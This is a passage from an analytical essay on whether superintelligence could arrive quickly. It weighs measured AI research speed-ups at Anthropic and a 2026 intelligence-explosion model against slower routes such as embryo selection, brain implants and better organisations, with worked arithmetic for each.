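The staff's figure of 12 and METR's figure of about 2 don't necessarily contradict each other. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort. Even if everyone's estimate of their own work were right, the company might not progress 12 times as fast, because its staff would still have to wait for training runs and share a limited supply of chips.

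Estimates differ on how much individual productivity gains speed up a company's overall progress. When Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain earlier in 2026, the company estimated that doubling the speed of overall progress would take about ten times that, or roughly a fortyfold gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions this and offers a guess of about fivefold. If the latest poll and METR's estimate were both right, the figure would be twelvefold, between the other two.

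The number of AI workers is no better a guide. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. If each had been as productive as a human researcher, we would expect a much greater effect than a doubling, unless adding researchers helps very little.

An experiment can separate the effect of better AI from other changes at a company. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

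The study compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how much either one helps compared with using no AI. It counted active human time and involved one task with an obvious score, so it is a poor estimate of progress at a whole laboratory. But the method is good, and METR could repeat it with longer and less tidy tasks.

### From a doubling to an explosion

If a process doubles in speed and then stays at that speed, the wait for superintelligence halves, but an explosion requires the speed to keep rising. In September 2026, a group of 22 authors examined whether the speed could keep rising. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Clark of Anthropic.

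Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. They concentrate on software, the fastest of the feedback loops. They think AI could automate most AI research within a few years, and perhaps all of it. They conclude that preliminary evidence makes an explosion possible, but say that productivity gains had not yet reached the level needed to start one.

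They begin with the number of workers that existing computers could support:

1. OpenAI can generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens of text a day.
2. AI models produce about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a working day.
3. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researcher-days of work every day.

The range is 2 million to 200 million, allowing for a factor of ten either way. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than present systems. Anthropic's 30,000 agents illustrate that such workers contribute little unless they are as good as experts.

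Four things might prevent the explosion: discoveries that get harder to make, a shortage of computing power or data, tasks that AI can't do, and steps that take a long time. Chan and colleagues have useful data mainly on the first. They call the evidence on computing power mixed. They have no measurements of how strongly tasks that resist automation would hold back progress, and no direct evidence about slow steps.

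To estimate how fast progress could accelerate, they use the growth model with the exponents *λ* (the benefit of more researchers) and *β* (the rising difficulty of discoveries). They average figures from three fields of AI research, which gives *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01. If the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, as it does now, each later doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today, and what would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

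This result is uncertain. For two of the three fields, the uncertainty range for the returns to research extends well below 1, where progress would slow down. A *λ* of 1.40 also means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's point that additional researchers duplicate one another's work. If *λ* were 0.6 and the ratio between the exponents stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take about three years.

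Training time could also limit the pace. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the ninth doubling takes about 16 days, but training a leading model can take three months or more. They say that companies could repeatedly improve an existing model without retraining it from the beginning, or find ways to train models faster, but that nobody knows how much either would help.

The calculation also leaves out any immediate gain from replacing thousands of human researchers with millions of automated ones, because it starts from today's rate of progress. If that gain were large, a tenfold acceleration would come sooner.

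Chan and colleagues also think AI might become superhuman at mathematics or computer hacking long before it becomes superhuman in general. They want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much research AI does, how fast models improve, and how they split spending among human researchers, AI researchers and experiments. The spending breakdown would help most with estimating the returns to research, and companies currently hold most of the data.

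## Enhanced humans, brain interfaces and organisations

Apart from trained AI and uploads, the routes to a superior intelligence start with people, by improving their brains, connecting their brains to computers or organising them better. Vinge included all of these in his 1993 list of routes. He thought that combining people with computers and networks, which he called intelligence amplification, was probably much easier than AI alone, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He also thought that much of it was happening unnoticed, and guessed that someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get full marks in any written intelligence test.

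In his 1998 exchange with Finney and colleagues, Vinge said amplification might develop slowly and then become explosive, and that it could arise unexpectedly from research that didn't seem relevant. The gentlest route he described was "Metaman", in which humanity and its machines gradually come to act as a single organism. He ranked amplification and Metaman as equally likely, but both as less likely than either a sudden takeoff in finely distributed computer systems or no singularity at all. He called betting on such things foolish and gave no calculation for any of these outcomes.

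We can check these guesses by asking how large the first gain would be, how long one cycle of improvement takes, and how much each gain helps produce the next.

### Choosing among embryos

Intelligence, as measured by IQ tests, depends partly on thousands of genetic variants that each have a tiny effect. Researchers estimate the effects by comparing the DNA and test results of many people. They can then add up the effects of the variants that a new person carries, which gives a *polygenic score*:

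*S* = *b*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + *b*<sub>3</sub>*x*<sub>3</sub> + …

Each *x* is how many copies of a variant the person has (0, 1 or 2), and each *b* is that variant's estimated effect. IVF clinics can test a few cells from each embryo, and parents can choose the embryo with the highest score.

Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much embryo selection could raise IQ in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their results, they assumed that the genetic potential of one couple's embryos varies with a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. Choosing the best of ten would then add 11.5 points on average, if that potential could be predicted perfectly. By the same arithmetic, choosing the best of a hundred would add about 19.

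Real scores are much less accurate. They also tend to look more accurate than they are, because they can pick up the social advantages of families that carry certain variants. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that researchers can remove this effect by comparing siblings, which is also the comparison parents make when they choose between embryos.

The most accurate score with a published test on siblings seems to be the one in *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026). An earlier preprint, *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*, reports that the new score accounts for 16.4 per cent of the differences in test results among unrelated people. Among siblings, the 2026 paper puts the association with ability at about 0.45, after correcting for the unreliability of short tests. For ten embryos, this works out as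 follows:

1. One standard deviation of ability is 15 IQ points, so one standard deviation of the score goes with 0.45 × 15 = 6.75 points.
2. About half of all genetic variation occurs within families. The scores of one couple's embryos therefore vary about 0.71 times (the square root of a half) as much as those of unrelated people, which leaves a standard deviation of about 4.8 points.
3. The highest of ten random values from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying this by 4.8 gives a gain of about 7.3 points.

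| Embryos | Gain with perfect prediction | Gain with the 2026 score | Estimate in *How to Make Superbabies* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 5.6 | None given |
| 10 | 11.5 | 7.3 | 6 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 12.0 | 10.5 |
| 200 | 20.6 | 13.1 | 11.5 |

Genetic prediction has improved quickly. Science News' *Why screening DNA for 'designer babies' probably won't work* describes a simulation in which choosing the best of ten embryos gained about three IQ points. Medical Xpress (2019) reports 2.5 points for five embryos. But better prediction can't help much with the other limit, which is that each extra embryo adds less. Going from ten embryos to a hundred adds fewer points than going from one to ten.

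Clinics would also achieve less than the table suggests. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis, points out that a typical patient has about five embryos and that the best one may not survive freezing or implantation. With the best score available in 2016, choosing from ten embryos should have added about three points, but a model based on real patients gave only 0.39 to 0.68. If the same proportion holds for the 2026 score, it would add one to two points in practice.

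The new score is also proprietary, and the company that sells it doesn't fully disclose how it works, although the score's developers say that a version built from public data gives similar results. Live Science (2026) notes that there is no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be before clinics use it, and that little forces companies to be open about the science. In African Americans, the score keeps only 66 per cent of its effect, which would reduce the 7.3 points to 4.8.

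Even the full 7.3 points would take a long time to matter, because a selected child needs about 25 years to become a researcher who could improve the method. During much of the twentieth century, average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade, possibly partly because of better nutrition and less exposure to lead. That is 7.5 points in 25 years, about the same as the gain from choosing among ten embryos, and it affected whole populations. Psychologists disagree about how much of this was a real gain in ability, but the rise didn't start an intelligence explosion.

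### Repeated selection in the laboratory

Shulman and Bostrom thought that ordinary selection would probably not have drastic effects by itself. *Iterated embryo selection* could have much larger ones, because it would fit many generations into part of one childhood:

1. Technicians choose the embryos with the best scores.
2. They take stem cells from these embryos and turn them into sperm and eggs, which might take six months or less.
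3. They combine the new sperm and eggs to make another set of embryos.
4. They repeat this until the gains are large enough, and only then does anyone become pregnant.

If each round added 11.5 points, ten rounds would add 115 in about five years. With the 2026 score, ten rounds would add 73. Both figures are optimistic, because each round uses up some of the variation that the next one needs. To avoid the effects of inbreeding, technicians would also have to start with many donors or use part of the selection to remove harmful variants.

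Another problem is that researchers fitted the scores to ordinary people. Only about one person in a billion should reach an IQ of 190, which is six standard deviations above average. No one can check whether a formula still works for combinations of variants that produce even higher scores, since there is nobody to test. According to *SRG 4*, the reading group's guide to these routes, Bostrom nevertheless suggested in his 2014 book that genetic methods might produce a population whose average member is more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived.

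The method doesn't yet exist for humans. *Iterated embryo selection*, a wiki entry, identifies making sperm and eggs from stem cells as the main technical obstacle. It cites a median forecast on the website Metaculus that the first birth from such cells would happen by 2033. A child born that year would be 25 in 2058. Repeated selection would take longer, because it needs several reliable rounds before a pregnancy.

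An enhanced person can help improve the selection method only after growing up, so the first cycle of self-improvement takes about 30 years, including five years of laboratory work. The six-month rounds of selection can be short because no embryo has to live, learn or think between them, but for the same reason the method doesn't improve as the embryos do. Even if technicians finished a dozen rounds in a year, which *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* describes as possible, the cycle would still take 26 years.

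A comment in *SRG 4* replaces the machine in Good's argument with an "ultraintelligent person". This version is as valid as the original, and it would still hold if each generation took thirty years. Another commenter replied that an ultraintelligent wasp might far surpass all other wasps and still be unable to build a simple computer. Similarly, a person far more intelligent than everyone else might still be unable to create a more intelligent successor.

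The enhanced people might also not be superintelligent as defined here. A third commenter imagined someone three standard deviations above the mathematician John von Neumann. Such a person could probably master any field but wouldn't have the time or memory to master all of them. *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom’s Superintelligence* reports that Bostrom expected biological enhancement alone to produce at most a weak form of superintelligence.

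### Connecting a brain to a computer

Implants already let some paralysed people communicate or move a robot arm. Vinge thought that even a link of 100 bits per second would be very useful to stroke patients who could otherwise only choose from menus. At roughly one bit per letter, someone who speaks 150 words a minute produces about 15 bits per second, so such a link would be several times as fast as speech.

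However, an implant that greatly helps a patient may do very little for a healthy person. An implant that restores normal speech, for example, gives the patient an ability that most people already have. Bostrom argued in his 2014 book that enhancement is likely to be much harder than treatment for this reason, and that healthy people would need a very large benefit to accept brain surgery. The risks include infection, bleeding and electrodes that move. In one study, Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than a comparison group on verbal fluency, attention and memory.

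He also doubted that the brain needs a faster input. The human eye already sends it nearly 10 million bits per second, and a large part of the brain specialises in interpreting them. Yet a person who reads 250 words a minute takes in only about 25 bits of text a second. Understanding the words is the slow part, so sending them faster wouldn't help. To speed up understanding, engineers would have to add to nearly the whole brain, and a device that could do the work of a whole brain would be an AI, which would work just as well outside the skull, without surgery.

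A different problem with sending thoughts directly between brains is that each brain represents ideas in its own way, so there is no common format for sending them.

A better case for interfaces is that people think much faster than they can speak or type, and an implant that read their intentions could remove the delay. But if a researcher spends 10 per cent of the working day typing and speaking, Amdahl's law limits the gain from instant output to about 11 per cent. Someone who spends half the day that way could at most double their speed, but a lot of that time presumably goes into deciding what to say.

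Vinge recognised that adding a fast connection to a fully developed brain would be difficult. He suggested that it might work if the electrodes were present while the brain was forming, and proposed experiments on animal embryos. In humans, this would give up the main advantage of implants over genetic selection, which is that adults can use them, and each new design would require waiting for another child to grow up.

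Connecting people to computers can also make the human part of the team less important. In 1993 Vinge recommended letting teams of humans and computers play in chess tournaments. For some years, a competent player with a laptop could beat both the best humans and much more powerful computers. But programs have improved so much that a human partner now probably adds little. Similarly, if a human-computer team became superintelligent at research, most of its later progress might come from the computer.

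### Firms and markets as minds

Damien Sullivan, a member of the same mailing list as Finney and Hanson, argued in 1998 that superhuman minds already exist. No single person fully understands a Boeing 747, he wrote, but a company can design and build one. Its chief executive is only human, yet makes decisions based on more information than any human could process. Markets assemble such organisations when people need them and dissolve them afterwards, as they did with the industries that supplied the Second World War and the Moon landings. On this view, the singularity has already happened, through language, money, writing and law. Vinge recalled that an audience member at a 1982 AI conference had said much the same and had dated the singularity to centuries ago.

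Sullivan is right that organisations can do things no individual can. Whether this makes them superior intelligences depends on which tasks one counts. A company is better than any person at designing an airliner, but it may be no better than its best mathematician at proving a theorem. No company today is a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, since that would have to be far better than today's best companies.

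If organisations count as superior intelligences, they are the only kind with a long history, and that history is evidence against the general claim. Large companies and states have existed for centuries without quickly producing a superintelligence. They did eventually produce computers and AI laboratories, so one could say the process worked, but very slowly. If organisations don't count, anyone who defends the general claim still has to explain how a better organisation would suddenly become a superior intelligence.

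There are several reasons why organisations have improved gradually. Their members communicate slowly, at tens of bits per second, whereas computers can exchange billions. The number of possible conversations also grows much faster than the number of members. For *n* people it is

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

so a team of ten has 45 pairs and a company of a thousand has 499,500. Companies deal with this by having most people talk only to a few others, which loses information.

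Good organisations are also hard to copy. Sullivan thought that Western companies depend on widespread literacy, reliable contracts, general trust and a working price system. Other countries can understand how such companies work but still be unable to imitate them, because those conditions spread slowly.

Bostrom suggests improving organisations through better communication, better incentives and less bureaucratic failure. Most of these reduce waste, so the gains have a limit. If a company wastes half its effort, eliminating the waste doubles its output, but it can't do this twice. Inventions like writing, printing and currency raised the limit, but they came centuries apart.

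This slow growth involves feedback, since better organisations invent better tools for organising. Sullivan described a similar loop in chip design, where engineers use each generation of chips to design the next. He expected this to produce exponential growth but saw no reason for it to become explosive. The record so far supports him, although it covers organisations in which humans do most of the thinking.

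### When a slow route leads to a fast one

Two commenters in *SRG 4* disagreed about whether organisations could become much more intelligent. One thought they had nearly reached their limit. The other replied that there is no upper limit for a team of humans with better and better AI. The first then pointed out that most of the superintelligence would come from the AI. This is a good objection, and it also applies to enhanced humans and brain interfaces. People often think one of these routes would be fast when the speed would come from the route that takes over from it.

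Bostrom expected most routes to lead eventually to machine superintelligence. If enhanced people took twenty years to build an AI or an upload, and it then became superintelligent in one year, the last stage would be fast, but superintelligence would arrive 21 years after the first superior human mind.

Human enhancement could still bring AI sooner. Suppose that AI is *T* years away at the present pace, and that enhanced researchers start work after *g* years and make research *m* times as fast. If *T* is greater than *g*, the new wait is

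*g* + (*T* − *g*)/*m*

If *g* is 25 years and *m* is 2, an AI that was 40 years away would arrive in 32.5 years, and one that was 100 years away would arrive in 62.5. If AI were 20 years away, the enhanced children couldn't speed it up because they would still be at university when it arrived. However much they later sped up research, they couldn't make AI arrive in less than 25 years.

Smaller improvements that work on adults have no such delay. If better management or software made AI research 10 per cent faster from today, an AI 20 years away would arrive in about 18. For organisations, the indirect path is therefore more plausible than the direct one. AI laboratories already follow it when their staff use AI to do research, and how quickly that research accelerates depends mainly on the AI.

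| Route | Likely first gain | Time for one cycle | Whether the gain feeds the next cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among ten embryos | About 7 IQ points, probably less in practice | At least 25 years | Weakly, once the children become researchers |
| Repeated embryo selection | Perhaps 70 to 115 IQ points, if the scores keep working | 26 to 30 years | Possibly strongly, but only after the children grow up |
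| Brain interfaces | Large for some patients, small for healthy people | Probably years for each new device and its trials | Weakly, because the brain itself doesn't improve |
| Organisations and networks | Small and hard to measure | Years to decades | Yes, but slowly |
| Uploads | Potentially large gains in speed or numbers, if hardware allows | Possibly hours to months for changes in software | Yes for speed and cost; unknown for quality of thought |
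| Trained AI | About a doubling in the pace of progress at Anthropic, by METR's estimate | Days to months | Yes, but nobody has shown that it is strong enough for an explosion |

The length of each cycle matters a great deal, even when the gains are equal. If every cycle made researchers 10 per cent more productive, their productivity would double in a little over seven cycles. That would take about 180 years if each cycle required a new generation of children, but less than two years if a new AI model arrived every three months.
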